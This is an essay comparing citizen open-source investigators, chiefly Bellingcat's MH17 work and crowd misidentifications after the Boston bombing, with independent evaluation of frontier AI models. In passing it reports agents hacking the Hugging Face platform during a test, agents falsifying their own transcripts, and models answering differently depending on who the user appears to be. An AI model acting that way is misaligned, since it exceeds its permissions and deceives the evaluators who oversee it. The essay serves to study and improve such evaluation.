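# What the track record of citizen investigators teaches about independent AI evaluation

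## Citizen investigators and independent AI evaluators: what each does and how far they compare

Citizen investigators look into wars, crimes and official claims without the authority of a police force, court or intelligence service. Many start as amateurs. Independent AI evaluators test AI systems that other organizations build and control. Both groups try to establish facts about subjects far more powerful than themselves and have to persuade readers who have no particular reason to trust them.

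### Open-source investigation

Citizen investigators mostly practice open-source investigation, which relies wholly or partly on publicly available material such as videos, satellite images and records. In March 2012 Eliot Higgins, an unemployed British office worker who was looking after his child at home, started a blog about the Syrian civil war under the pseudonym Brown Moses. He had no training in weapons and taught himself. Each day he checked more than 450 YouTube channels for footage of weapons, noting when and where new types appeared and who had them. He documented cluster bombs that the Syrian government denied using, and noticed a flow of Croatian-made weapons that The New York Times later reported on.

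In July 2014 Higgins used money from a Kickstarter campaign to launch Bellingcat, a website where he and other volunteers could publish investigations and teach their methods. Three days later a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine. The crash became the group's first major investigation, and a Dutch-led international team later reached similar findings. In its first year Bellingcat consisted of Higgins and eight volunteers. By 2021 it had 25 staff and a base in the Netherlands, and it earned a good part of its income by running workshops in open-source investigation.

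### What an evaluation of a frontier model involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its developer is the company that builds and controls it. An evaluation is an empirical test of what such a model can do, how safe it is and what risks it carries. In the simplest kind, the evaluator gives the model tasks and scores its answers. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, describes two common formats, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Evaluators used to treat models as chatbots that answered one question at a time, but as OpenAI points out, current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps, so the tests have become longer. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, describes one example in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*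 (2026). In the ExploitGym benchmark, an agent (a model running with tools) has to break into software through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in.

The score depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. A weak attempt can miss a dangerous ability. The score also depends on what the evaluator is allowed to see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about the model and the time allowed. The table follows the paper's classification for the first two.

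| What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The public product only | Query the released version, as any customer can | Safety filters can hide the model's real abilities, and usage limits can prevent enough test runs |
| Black-box access before release | Query the model and read its outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning | No view of the model's internal workings |
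| Grey-box access | Also read some internal values, such as the probabilities behind each word | The view is partial, and the developer risks exposing design secrets |
| White-box access | Read all the internal values and retrain the model for a test | The developer faces the greatest risk of theft or tampering |
| Internal information | Study training data, the developer's own test results and its safeguards | The evaluator often cannot verify what the developer hands over |

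The time evaluators get with a model varies just as widely, from none before release to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues note that the private evaluator Apollo Research and the UK government's AI institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Most outside assessment falls in the top row of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, and that when developers give more access, they do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. Developers have started to offer the access in the bottom row. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. OpenAI promised something similar, though its pilot appeared much more restrictive as described in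 NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Access to files may not be enough. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says auditors "need access to people, primarily," because having a million documents leaves them as stuck as having none.

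### First-party, second-party and third-party evaluation

Researchers often classify evaluations by how independent they are of the developer. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call an evaluation first-party if the developer does it in-house, second-party if the developer contracts it out, and third-party if it is independent of the developer. First-party evaluations are the most common. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their models, and classed 68% of the evaluations as internal.

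People in the field use the labels inconsistently. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes developers engaging "third-party assessors" at times and depths that suit the assessment, which looks more like second-party work on the scale above. Some arrangements do not fit any of the three labels well, such as METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

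METR took no payment for that work. It is funded by donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office, and accepts no funding from AI companies, so in financial terms this was third-party work. But OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered, supplied the data, hosted the three investigators on its premises for six days, and could remove any non-public information from the published text. It also gave METR free credits for running its models, and the team estimates it used about $400,000 worth. The investigators knew that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions.

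Payment alone therefore seems a poor test of independence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that the company controls the terms whether it invites evaluators or pays them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independence more strictly. Independent evaluators can use their own judgment about methods and interpretation, and can communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They also need the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts. METR's investigation meets parts of this definition but fits others less well. It is least confusing to call any person or body outside the developer a third-party evaluator, and then to state separately who paid, who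 set the scope and who had final say over the text.

### What the two groups share

Neither citizen investigators nor independent AI evaluators can compel anyone to hand over evidence. Higgins could not order the Syrian army to open its arsenals, and a developer can refuse to give a private evaluator its logs. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that independent evaluation currently depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

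New laws are beginning to change this for some evaluators. An Illinois statute will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California's law of September 2026 lets organizations earn an official designation as verifiers but does not require any developer to use one. Regulators may get much stronger powers than private evaluators have on their own. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit, welcomed a draft text under the EU's AI Act that would give the European Commission access to model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and hosting infrastructure, along with any access a provider gives its own employees.

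Neither group has authority, so both earn belief by showing work that others can repeat. A reader who doubts where a clip was filmed can open it, find the same satellite image and compare the buildings. Similarly, a second evaluator can check an AI finding by giving the same model the same tasks and seeing whether the results are compatible. Deeper access makes this harder. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish all its safety information, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that evaluators should instead see it in private and publish reasoned conclusions. Brundage and colleagues defend the same arrangement, pointing to financial auditors. It probably allows better-informed findings than public testing does, but the public has to trust the evaluator, and Higgins, who had no credentials, could not ask for that trust.

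The comparison between the two fields is an inference. Writers on AI evaluation have mostly looked to other precedents. Brundage and colleagues drew on audit and product testing, and Longpre and colleagues drew on the reporting of software flaws. AI evaluators can borrow practices from citizen investigators, whose experience is not proof that those practices work on AI models.

### Four differences that limit the comparison

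**The developer holds most of the evidence.** Material from the Syrian war came from a great many people with phones, so no single party could withhold all of it. For a frontier model, the company under examination holds the training data, the logs and the unreleased versions. In the Hugging Face case, METR worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts (full records of single model runs), all supplied by OpenAI. When the investigators noted gaps, OpenAI, to its credit, invited them back and provided a broader set, but they had no way to require this. Anyone can still test a public product, and can study a model much more closely if its weights are downloadable.

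**A model's behavior varies from run to run.** Whether a missile launcher stood at a certain crossroads on a certain afternoon has one fixed answer. A model, however, usually produces text by drawing each piece from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal once and to dangerous instructions the next time. Longpre and colleagues write that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, which makes it hard to judge whether a flaw exists or whether the developer has fixed it.

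If a behavior appears in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a behavior that appears in 1% of runs, an evaluator has only about a 63% chance of seeing it in 100 runs and needs roughly 300 runs to reach 95%. So if one evaluator reports such a behavior and a second sees nothing in 100 runs, the second has not refuted the first. A single alarming transcript proves that the behavior can happen but gives almost no idea how often.

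**Developers change and withdraw models.** An investigator who saves an online video before it disappears can keep examining it, but an evaluator who saves a transcript has only a record of what the model did and cannot run the model again after the developer retires it. Users often cannot tell which version they are using, and a flaw may be impossible to reproduce once the developer has fixed it. Charnock and colleagues treat lasting access to the same model as a condition for independent replication. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

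The problem can arise even before release. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an early caution about OpenAI's GPT-4 from the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. The center believed that judging the launched model reliably would require experiments on the final version and fine-tuning (additional training for particular tasks) by the center itself.

**A model may behave differently when it detects a test.** People under investigation also deceive, and Bellingcat has accused the Russian defense ministry of altering satellite images, but a crater in a photograph stays the same whoever looks at it. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied only the user's identity. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that answers tended to be more cautious, and the reasoning longer and more critical, when the user appeared to work at an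 AI lab. This is evidence that models respond to who the user is, which is not quite the same as detecting a test, but an evaluator has to worry about both. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do, according to Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt.

The record of a run can also be unreliable. In the Hugging Face incident, agents researched how to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small in scale.

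### Who has the means to evaluate

Higgins could begin with public videos and spare time. Evaluating a frontier model takes computing power and access to the model, and both are unevenly distributed. Adan and colleagues examined this in November 2026 with a framework that separates design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how, and infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. The researchers call it a "control gap" when people contribute a great deal to an evaluation but hold neither kind of authority.

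The framework was first applied to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In four of them, African participants supplied data, labor or some of the design while outside institutions controlled the infrastructure. In five, Africans led the design but lacked infrastructure of their own, and none of these projects was more than partially independent. The other three combined African-led design with at least partial control over infrastructure, and two of them, Sunbird AI in Uganda and the South African project SAfriSenti, were highly independent. Twelve cases is a small sample, and the link between control over infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, as the paper acknowledges, because its definition of independence includes the ability to run tests.

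Poverty does not explain the whole pattern. Adan and colleagues also coded the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises, and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the 2025 exercise on AI agents, but the published documents show no sign that it ran any model. They also show no sign that Canada, a rich country, ran any in the three exercises. It is unclear from the documents whether either chose that role. Automated scoring in the 2025 exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, yet the Kenyan staff best placed to notice errors in Kiswahili had little control over the scoring tools.

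Evaluators can do useful work on a small budget. Sunbird's study of how much training data its systems needed took about 20 hours of processor time, and SAfriSenti had no outside funding. But none of the five African benchmarking projects documents access to a model before its release or to the internals of a proprietary model, so their evidence comes after the developer has decided to release the model.

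## What open-source investigators got right and how it was confirmed

Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) is probably the best-tested case in open-source investigation, because police, judges and international bodies later examined the same events with powers that Bellingcat lacked. The plane crashed on July 17, 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Bellingcat's main contribution was to trace a missile launcher's route across eastern Ukraine and link the launcher to a Russian brigade.

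### Locating and dating the launcher

In the days around the crash, photographs and videos appeared online showing a Buk anti-aircraft missile launcher moving through territory held by pro-Russian separatists. In Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014), Higgins and five colleagues worked out where the images were taken and, in most cases, roughly when.

An investigator locates an image by comparing fixed features, such as buildings, junctions and signs, with satellite pictures or street photographs until only one place fits. If the date is known, the direction of the shadows then shows the approximate time of day, because the sun's direction at each hour is predictable.

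| Place | Estimated time | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Donetsk | About 11:00 am, according to the magazine Paris Match, which published the photograph; the shadows fit | A tweet reported a Buk heading east through the city |
| Zuhres | About 11:40 am, according to a tweet that someone later deleted; the team could not verify it | The video shows the same highway, about 36 km further east |
| Torez | About 12:30 pm, from shadows | Residents' posts, and interviews by Guardian and BuzzFeed reporters |
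| Snizhne | About 1:30 pm, from shadows | AP reporters saw a launcher with four missiles there about three hours before the crash |
| Luhansk | Early on July 18, according to Ukraine's interior ministry; the team could not fix the time | At least one missile is missing, and so is the netting visible in Torez |

The first four sightings run eastward in a plausible order, so the route does not depend on any single time being exact. Paris Match called the phone number painted on the truck's side and reached the owner, who said that separatists had stolen the truck and that there was no other like it in the region. By Snizhne the launcher was off the truck and driving south under its own power.

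Russia's defense ministry told reporters that the Luhansk video was filmed in Krasnoarmeysk, a town under Ukrainian control, and cited an address on a roadside billboard. Bellingcat located the scene in separatist-held Luhansk and published a resident's photograph of the same billboard so that readers could compare it with the video.

### Tying the launcher to a Russian brigade

The team then tried to find out where the launcher had come from. It collected 16 videos that people in Russia had posted of a military convoy traveling from Kursk toward the Ukrainian border between June 23 and 25, and worked out where each one was filmed. It linked the convoy to the 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, which is based in Kursk, because the brigade's soldiers had posted photographs of vehicles with the same number plates and markings.

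One launcher appeared in eight of the videos. The middle digit of its number had worn away, so the team called it "Buk 3x2". Crews do not paint markings in exactly the same position on every Buk, and this one also had a stray white mark on its side skirt, the panel above the tracks. The team flattened the angled Paris Match photograph, laid it over an image of 3x2 and found that the markings lined up.

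The team also compared the launchers' side skirts, which dent easily, treating the outline of the damage like a fingerprint. Of the launchers it compared, 3x2 fitted the Paris Match photograph best, but one part of the outline did not match. The team reasoned that damage sticking outward would look distorted in the flattened photograph, and then found such damage at that spot in two of the Russian videos. An explanation thought up after a mismatch deserves some suspicion, but the videos could have shown this one to be wrong. A more serious weakness is that the team published outlines for only four other launchers and had no measured error rate for the method.

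Bellingcat concluded that separatists had controlled a Buk on the day of the crash, and that there was "strong evidence" that the Russian military had supplied it. It did not identify a crew, a launch site or whoever gave the order to fire, and it could not say when 3x2 had left the convoy. It described the launcher as one that "many have linked" to the crash and expected the official investigation to answer much of the rest. Press coverage was less careful. Quinn (2014), in *Investigative Citizen Journalists Report That MH17 Downed by Rebels*, reported in The Moscow Times that Bellingcat had asserted that separatists shot down the plane. Bellingcat later stated, in a summary quoted by the Kyiv Post, that the launcher had fired the missile and returned to Russia the next morning.

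### What the Joint Investigation Team confirmed

The Joint Investigation Team (JIT), made up of Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine, ran the criminal investigation. In September 2016 it concluded that a Buk missile fired from separatist-controlled farmland near Pervomaiskyi had brought down the plane, and that the launcher had come from Russia and returned there.

Confirming the brigade took longer. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Update investigation JIT MH17* (2018) records that in May 2018 the JIT announced it had made its own "fingerprint" of the launcher, compared it with many others and traced it to the 53rd Brigade. Bellingcat had reached the same conclusion three and a half years earlier. A senior Dutch police officer acknowledged this, but said the JIT had to base its conclusions on evidence that would stand up in court, which takes time.

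The JIT's match shows that professional investigators, working with more comparison vehicles, reached the same answer as Bellingcat. It is weaker as corroboration, meaning support from evidence that does not share the first evidence's source or likely errors. Both groups relied on images of the same launcher and convoy, so a flaw in the footage could have misled both. The JIT had probably also seen Bellingcat's reasoning, since Bellingcat gave it an uncensored report on the brigade's soldiers in 2016.

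Better corroboration came in 2023. The JIT had found the brigade's transport orders in the email accounts of several people, including officers. According to the Netherlands Police's *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023* (2023), the route and number plates in the orders matched those in the convoy footage. The orders were not written to be published online, and Bellingcat had not used them in its 2014 work.

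The JIT never identified the crew. Three officers' names came up, but investigators could not confirm that any of them was involved. They also checked four soldiers whose names and photographs had circulated on Twitter in 2022 as the supposed crew, and found no indication that any of them took part. The JIT found "strong indications" that the Russian president had decided to supply the weapon, but according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *JIT MH17* (2023), the evidence did not meet the standard of proof for a conviction. As head of state, he was also immune from prosecution.

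### What the Dutch court confirmed

On November 17, 2022, the District Court of The Hague found that a Buk missile fired from a field near Pervomaiskyi had destroyed Flight MH17. The *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) gives the court's reasons. The judges had much evidence that volunteers could not get, including intercepted phone calls, phone mast records, a witness who had served with the separatists near the field, and fragments from the wreckage and from a crew member's body.

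They also used public images after forensic checks. Photographs from Torez and Snizhne showed a trail of smoke, and the lines of sight from the two towns crossed just west of Pervomaiskyi. Forensic specialists examined the camera and memory card used for the Torez pictures, and the Dutch weather service verified the time. The court itself ordered further tests on a video of the launcher in Snizhne and a photograph of it in Donetsk. The experts found no sign of manipulation.

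The judges sentenced three separatist commanders, Igor Girkin, Sergei Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko, to life imprisonment in their absence. They acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov. He had known about the launcher and had not objected to its use, but the judges found no proof that he had contributed to its deployment or had the authority to stop it. Evidence of where the launcher was, and even that Pulatov had met the convoy carrying it, was not enough to establish that he was criminally responsible for the shot.

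Only Pulatov sent lawyers, so the case against the other three went largely unchallenged. His lawyers did contest the account of the missile, arguing for a different launch site and relying on work by Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk. The judges accepted that the company had expertise, but because of its ties to the Russian state and its own interest in the outcome, they would credit its findings only if others could verify and reproduce them. Independent experts agreed that the company's methods were not transparent, and the court gave the findings no weight.

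The judges did not explain the crew's actions or say who ordered the launch and why. They thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. They traced the launcher to Russia in general terms, and the attribution to the 53rd Brigade comes from the JIT and Bellingcat.

### What the 2025 rulings confirmed

Two international bodies ruled in 2025 on whether Russia was responsible as a state. On May 12 the Council of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, voted that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council had never decided the merits of a dispute between member states. Because it is made up of governments, its vote is weaker evidence on a forensic question than a criminal judgment would be.

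On July 9, the 17 judges of the European Court of Human Rights then ruled unanimously that Russia was responsible. They agreed that the missile was fired intentionally, "most likely in the mistaken belief" that the plane was military, as FlightGlobal reported. The court also held Russia responsible for failing to investigate properly and for adding to the relatives' suffering, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025). It did not need to decide who had fired the missile, because Russia was responsible for the actions of both its own forces and the separatists. Neither ruling identified the crew.

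Russia denies involvement. In September 2025 it appealed the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice, contesting both the factual findings and the law (AP, 2025). It was still pursuing the case in November 2026. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) that Russia aims to expose bias among the investigators and courts that blamed it.

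### The Skripal and Navalny suspects

Bellingcat's best-known later identifications depended much more on private data. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. British prosecutors charged two men who had traveled as "Alexander Petrov" and "Ruslan Boshirov", and police said the names were probably false. The men told Russian television they were tourists.

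Bellingcat and The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, obtained the two men's passport files. Neither man seemed to have a history before 2009, and a file carried an instruction not to release information. To identify "Boshirov", the investigators guessed where such an officer would have trained and searched material about graduates of a military academy in Russia's far east. This led them to Anatoliy Chepiga, whose older passport photograph matched. For "Petrov", they assumed the cover identity had kept his real first name and date of birth, and searched leaked databases until they found Alexander Mishkin. They concluded that both men worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In September 2021 British police said they too could show that the suspects were Chepiga and Mishkin, though no court has tried either man.

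The second case concerned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, who fell ill on a flight from Siberia in August 2020. A German military laboratory found a nerve agent of the same family. That December, Bellingcat, The Insider, Der Spiegel and CNN named officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, who had followed him for years. The investigators had bought phone records and passenger lists from brokers in Russia, and looked for people who called one another and kept flying to the cities Navalny visited. Posing as an official, Navalny phoned one of the men and recorded him discussing the operation and the cleaning of Navalny's clothes. The FSB called the recording a fake. Britain and the United States later imposed sanctions on several of the officers. The sanctions are some evidence that the investigators were right, but the governments did not have to prove their case to a judge.

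Outsiders can repeat less of this work than of the MH17 investigation. Anyone could watch the convoy videos, but a reader who doubts a phone record would have to buy it again, probably breaking Russian law. The record might also be false, because a broker could alter it or a security service could plant it in the market. The investigators reduced this risk by comparing new purchases with databases that had leaked years earlier, before anyone had a reason to fake the entries. Navalny's recording was valuable partly because it did not come from a broker.

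Critics also consider buying records unethical because it gives officials and phone company staff a reason to sell private data, in a market that also serves stalkers and fraudsters. The sellers risk prison, and a suspect's phone records expose everyone he called. Bellingcat has responded that the market exists because of corruption in Russia, that the suspects were state officers linked to attempted murders, and that the Russian state would not investigate them. This is a fairly good defense of the choice of targets, but it does much less to justify exposing bystanders, and it would not justify buying data whenever public sources run out.

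### How much of this an AI evaluator can reproduce

These successes had several things in common, but we can't tell from a few successes how often similar work fails. Even Bellingcat's MH17 work included a disputed 2015 analysis of Russian satellite images.

Narrow claims are the easiest part of this work for an AI evaluator to copy. Bellingcat's 2014 report was mainly about where one vehicle had been, and the Skripal reports were about who two men were. An evaluator can be equally specific without anyone's permission, for instance by reporting that a named version of a model, using named tools, completed a task in 7 of 50 runs. But the evaluator may have less choice about what to investigate. OpenAI, for example, chose the dates that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident covered. Readers need to know whether a finding is narrow because the developer limited the investigation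 or because the evaluator limited the claim to fit the evidence.

Independent lines of evidence are much harder for AI evaluators to get. The MH17 images came from residents, soldiers, journalists and a satellite company, and no one person could have corrupted them all. An evaluator inside a company may receive thousands of transcripts, internal messages and test results, but they all come through the company. If each line of evidence has a chance *e* of misleading the evaluator, and *k* lines are independent, the chance that all of them mislead is *e*<sup>*k*</sup>, so two lines with a 10% chance each give 1%. If there is also a chance *c* that the developer's selection of records is misleading as a whole, the total becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)*e*<sup>*k*</sup>. With *c* at 5%, two lines give about 6%, and no number of extra transcripts brings the figure below 5%. These numbers are only illustrative,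 but one source outside the company can be worth more than another thousand files from inside it. To get outside evidence, evaluators can test the public product and ask for logs from the owner of any outside computers that a model has acted on.

Publishing the tasks, scoring code and transcripts works well for tests on public models, because others can rerun the tests while the model remains available. When internal records have to stay confidential, readers are in much the same position as with the Navalny phone records. Bellingcat's *MH17* (2016) suggests a partial remedy. The public version changed the names of soldiers in the 53rd Brigade and blurred their faces, but Bellingcat gave the JIT a version with their true identities. An evaluator could similarly publish a redacted report and give a regulator the full one, if the access agreement allows it. This would let someone other than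 the developer and the evaluator check the redacted material, though the public still could not.

An evaluator cannot arrange for a court or a police force to test its findings later. The JIT detonated a Buk missile to compare the fragments, and the Dutch judges could order new forensic examinations. Comparable powers over AI developers, such as the Illinois audits, are only beginning to appear. If such a test happens, the court's treatment of Almaz-Antey is a useful precedent. A developer knows its model better than anyone, as Almaz-Antey knew the Buk, but that is no reason to accept its results when nobody else can reproduce them.

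The Dutch judgment came eight years after Bellingcat's report, and experts could still examine the images. A court reviewing an AI evaluator's finding after that long will not be able to rerun the tests on a retired model unless someone has kept its weights, tools and logs.

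## What open-source investigators got wrong and the rules that followed

Bellingcat published its main report on the MH17 launcher almost four months after the crash. Reddit users, by contrast, tried to identify the Boston Marathon bombers in public during the manhunt in April 2013. Within hours of seeing the suspects' photographs, some of them had accused an innocent student. In *Sedition Hunters*, Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) describe Boston as the most researched large criminal investigation by an online crowd, and count four misidentifications.

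### How a crowd came to accuse Sunil Tripathi

Two bombs went off at the Boston Marathon on Monday, April 15, killing three people and injuring more than 180. The next day Reddit users set up a forum called Find Boston Bombers, which more than 3,000 people had joined by Wednesday. They searched photographs of spectators for anyone carrying a heavy-looking bag or not watching the race. One person they picked out was Salah Barhoun, a 17-year-old whose shoulder bag seemed to sag. The New York Post then put him and a friend on its front page under the headline "Bag men". Neither had anything to do with the bombing, and Barhoun said he feared for his life, according to the BBC's *Boston bombing*.

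At about 5 pm on Thursday the FBI published photographs of its two suspects, partly to stop the rumors. Hern (2013) pointed out in *When crowdsourcing goes wrong* that Reddit users' searches had turned up neither man. That evening a Reddit user linked to news reports about Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old Brown University student who had been missing since March 16, and asked whether he was the second bomber. Tripathi looked somewhat like one of the men in the grainy pictures.

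The forum had a rule against naming suspects without evidence, but the moderators left the post up. Some users objected, and Nextgov's *How Reddit Fueled the Scanner-Happy Media to Out Innocent Boston 'Suspects'* quotes one reply, "Leave the missing guy alone". But Morris reported in *Sunil Tripathi is innocent, still missing* that a former classmate seemed to confirm the match.

Tripathi's family had made a Facebook page in the hope that he would see it and call home. According to GBH's *Social Media's Rush to Judgment in the Boston Bombings* (2013), the accusation brought hateful messages to the page on Thursday night, and the family took it down shortly after 10 pm, which left them with one fewer way of looking for him.

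During the night, police chased the real bombers through the suburb of Watertown while Reddit users transcribed police radio. At 2:42 am, a Twitter user who had been following the Tripathi rumors praised people online for trying to "be right, not first". A minute later, the same user tweeted that Boston police had identified two suspects, "Mike Mulugeta" and Sunil Tripathi.

The police had not named Sunil Tripathi or "Mike Mulugeta" as suspects in the bombing. James DiGioia listened to the recording from just before the tweet a dozen times and heard nothing like Tripathi's name, he reports in International Business Times' *The Sunil Tripathi Saga Is Not A Lesson About Police Scanners*. CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) explains that the other name came from an officer spelling out a surname, "M as in Mike, Mulugeta", in an unrelated matter, and "Mike" was mistaken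 for a first name.

Reporters repeated the tweet within minutes. The Dish's *Suspects identified* (2013) preserves a BuzzFeed reporter's message saying that Reddit had been right about the missing student "per the scanner". Journalists from AP, CNN, Bloomberg and Reuters phoned the family, and news trucks arrived at the house. Sunil Tripathi's sister Sangeeta got 58 calls between about 3 and 4 am. She had to persuade her mother, who thought Sunil might be calling, not to pick up.

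NBC's Pete Williams, who had spoken to the authorities, reported before dawn that Tripathi was not a suspect. The FBI named the Tsarnaev brothers that morning. Reddit's general manager apologized the following Monday for "online witch hunts". Tripathi's body was found in a river in Providence the next day, April 23. He had died by suicide on the day he went missing, a month before the bombing.

### Why five sources amounted to one

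By 3 am, five sources seemed to support the claim about Tripathi, but they largely depended on one another. They were a Reddit thread, a former classmate, a police scanner, several reporters on Twitter, and national news organizations that took the story seriously enough to phone the family. The news organizations were following Twitter, where the reporters had copied one tweet by someone who had been reading the Reddit rumors. The classmate knew Tripathi's face but was judging the same blurry FBI photographs as the Reddit users, possibly after seeing the rumor. The reporters believed the scanner had confirmed Reddit's guess, but the guess had probably led to the scanner report.

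Without the copies, the only evidence left was the resemblance and the disappearance. If only one young man in 10,000 looked as much like the photograph as Tripathi did, there would still be 2,000 such men among 20 million young American men, and at most one of them was the bomber. Hern said the crowd had no way to tell a needle from "a needle-like piece of hay". Tripathi's disappearance was separate evidence, but it was weak because people go missing for many reasons. It was also why he was in the news, where Reddit users could find him.

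Even the articles that cleared Tripathi spread part of the error. Hern wrote that his name had come up on the police scanner, and Morris attributed the rumor to a message on the scanner. Neither seems to have checked the recording.

Large groups of amateurs can be very accurate when they judge separately. First Draft's *A crash course in verification from the Boston Marathon bombing* quotes James Surowiecki of The New Yorker on a NASA project in which tens of thousands of volunteers marked craters on photographs of Mars. Their combined answers were about as good as an experienced geologist's. When volunteers work alone, their mistakes tend to cancel out. The Reddit users read each other's posts, so convincing mistakes attracted support.

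AI evaluators face the same problem when a finding spreads. Ten news stories about one transcript are still one piece of evidence. Two evaluators who test a model separately but use the same tasks and automated grader are better than one, though a fault in the tasks or the grader would mislead them both.

### Identifying the Capitol rioters

On January 6, 2021, more than 2,000 people attacked the US Capitol, and many of them filmed it. The FBI asked the public to help identify them, and volunteers organized under names such as Sedition Hunters and Deep State Dogs. Over the following year, 65,282 Twitter accounts posted 321,662 tweets with the #SeditionHunters hashtag. Yu and colleagues found that under 8% of those tweets were original and the rest were retweets. Fewer than 2% of accounts had retweet links with more than ten others. The Sedition Hunters were therefore a fairly small group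 of investigators with a large audience, whereas in Boston almost anyone could start an accusation.

They still made serious mistakes early on. One widely shared video showed a man in a hat marked "CFD" throwing a fire extinguisher at police. Twitter users decided he was David Quintavalle, a retired Chicago firefighter who looked similar. Quintavalle was about 700 miles from Washington that day and had shopping receipts to prove it, according to CBS Chicago's *Former Chicago Firefighter Fights To Clear Name After Being Falsely Blamed*. Callers threatened him and called him a murderer, and police parked a car outside his house to protect his family.

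The FBI instead arrested Robert Sanford, who had retired from the fire department of Chester, Pennsylvania. The letters on the hat were a real clue but matched more than one fire department. The tip reportedly came from someone who knew Sanford (Statter911, *Mystery solved*, 2021). His arrest was separate from the investigation into the police officer's death, which strangers were blaming on Quintavalle.

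*Sedition Hunters* (Venkatagiri, Mohanty and colleagues, 2021) describes another error. People concluded that a suspect had taped over the logo on his hat, but the "tape" was an artifact of the AI software they had used to sharpen the picture. The researchers also found that a tweet naming Quintavalle, from an account with more than 26,000 followers, was still online months later.

The volunteers also had many confirmed successes. They collected several images of each suspect, gave each one a nickname, and tracked them in shared spreadsheets. One volunteer used the songs playing in the background to work out when clips were filmed. Forrest Rogers of Deep State Dogs went frame by frame through footage of an attack on a police officer, watching only the hand that held the Taser, then found the same man elsewhere with his face visible. The authorities later charged Daniel Rodriguez, and prosecutors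 cited two of the group's videos, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI Keeps Using Clues From Volunteer Sleuths* (2021). By August 2021, prosecutors had filed more than 575 criminal complaints, at least 13 of which mentioned the Sedition Hunters by name. Michigan Public's *2 Capitol riot suspects were arrested from online sleuths' info, documents show* (2022) reported that the FBI credited online sleuths' information for two more arrests in a single day in February 2022.

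The *Jan 6 series* from ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, gives a much larger figure. ISD studied 893 defendants whose charging documents described how law enforcement had identified them. In 92.5% of these cases, or about 826, the charges rested at least partly on open-source research. Much of that research was the FBI's own or came from journalists and acquaintances, so the figure shows how much the method mattered but is weak evidence of how often the volunteers were right.

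### Sending names to the FBI

After a string of misidentifications, several leading Sedition Hunters accounts began telling their followers to send names directly to the FBI. Their posters carried a suspect's picture and nickname, with the instruction "Please DO NOT post names on social media". A wanted poster works because many people see the face and one of them may recognize it. Publishing the name adds almost nothing, as Hern had argued after Boston. The FBI can also check a name against records that volunteers cannot get. If the name is wrong, it should go no further, though an agent may still visit the person.

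The rule is voluntary, and Yu and colleagues found no mechanism for monitoring or preventing violations. Reddit users made much the same promise in 2013, insisting that they were sending clues only to the FBI and publishing no names. But by Wednesday night that week, someone had found the Facebook pages of Barhoun and his friend, according to The Daily Beast's *How the Internet Accused a High School Student of Terrorism*. The Sedition Hunters probably did better because a few accounts that had adopted the rule produced most of what everyone else saw.

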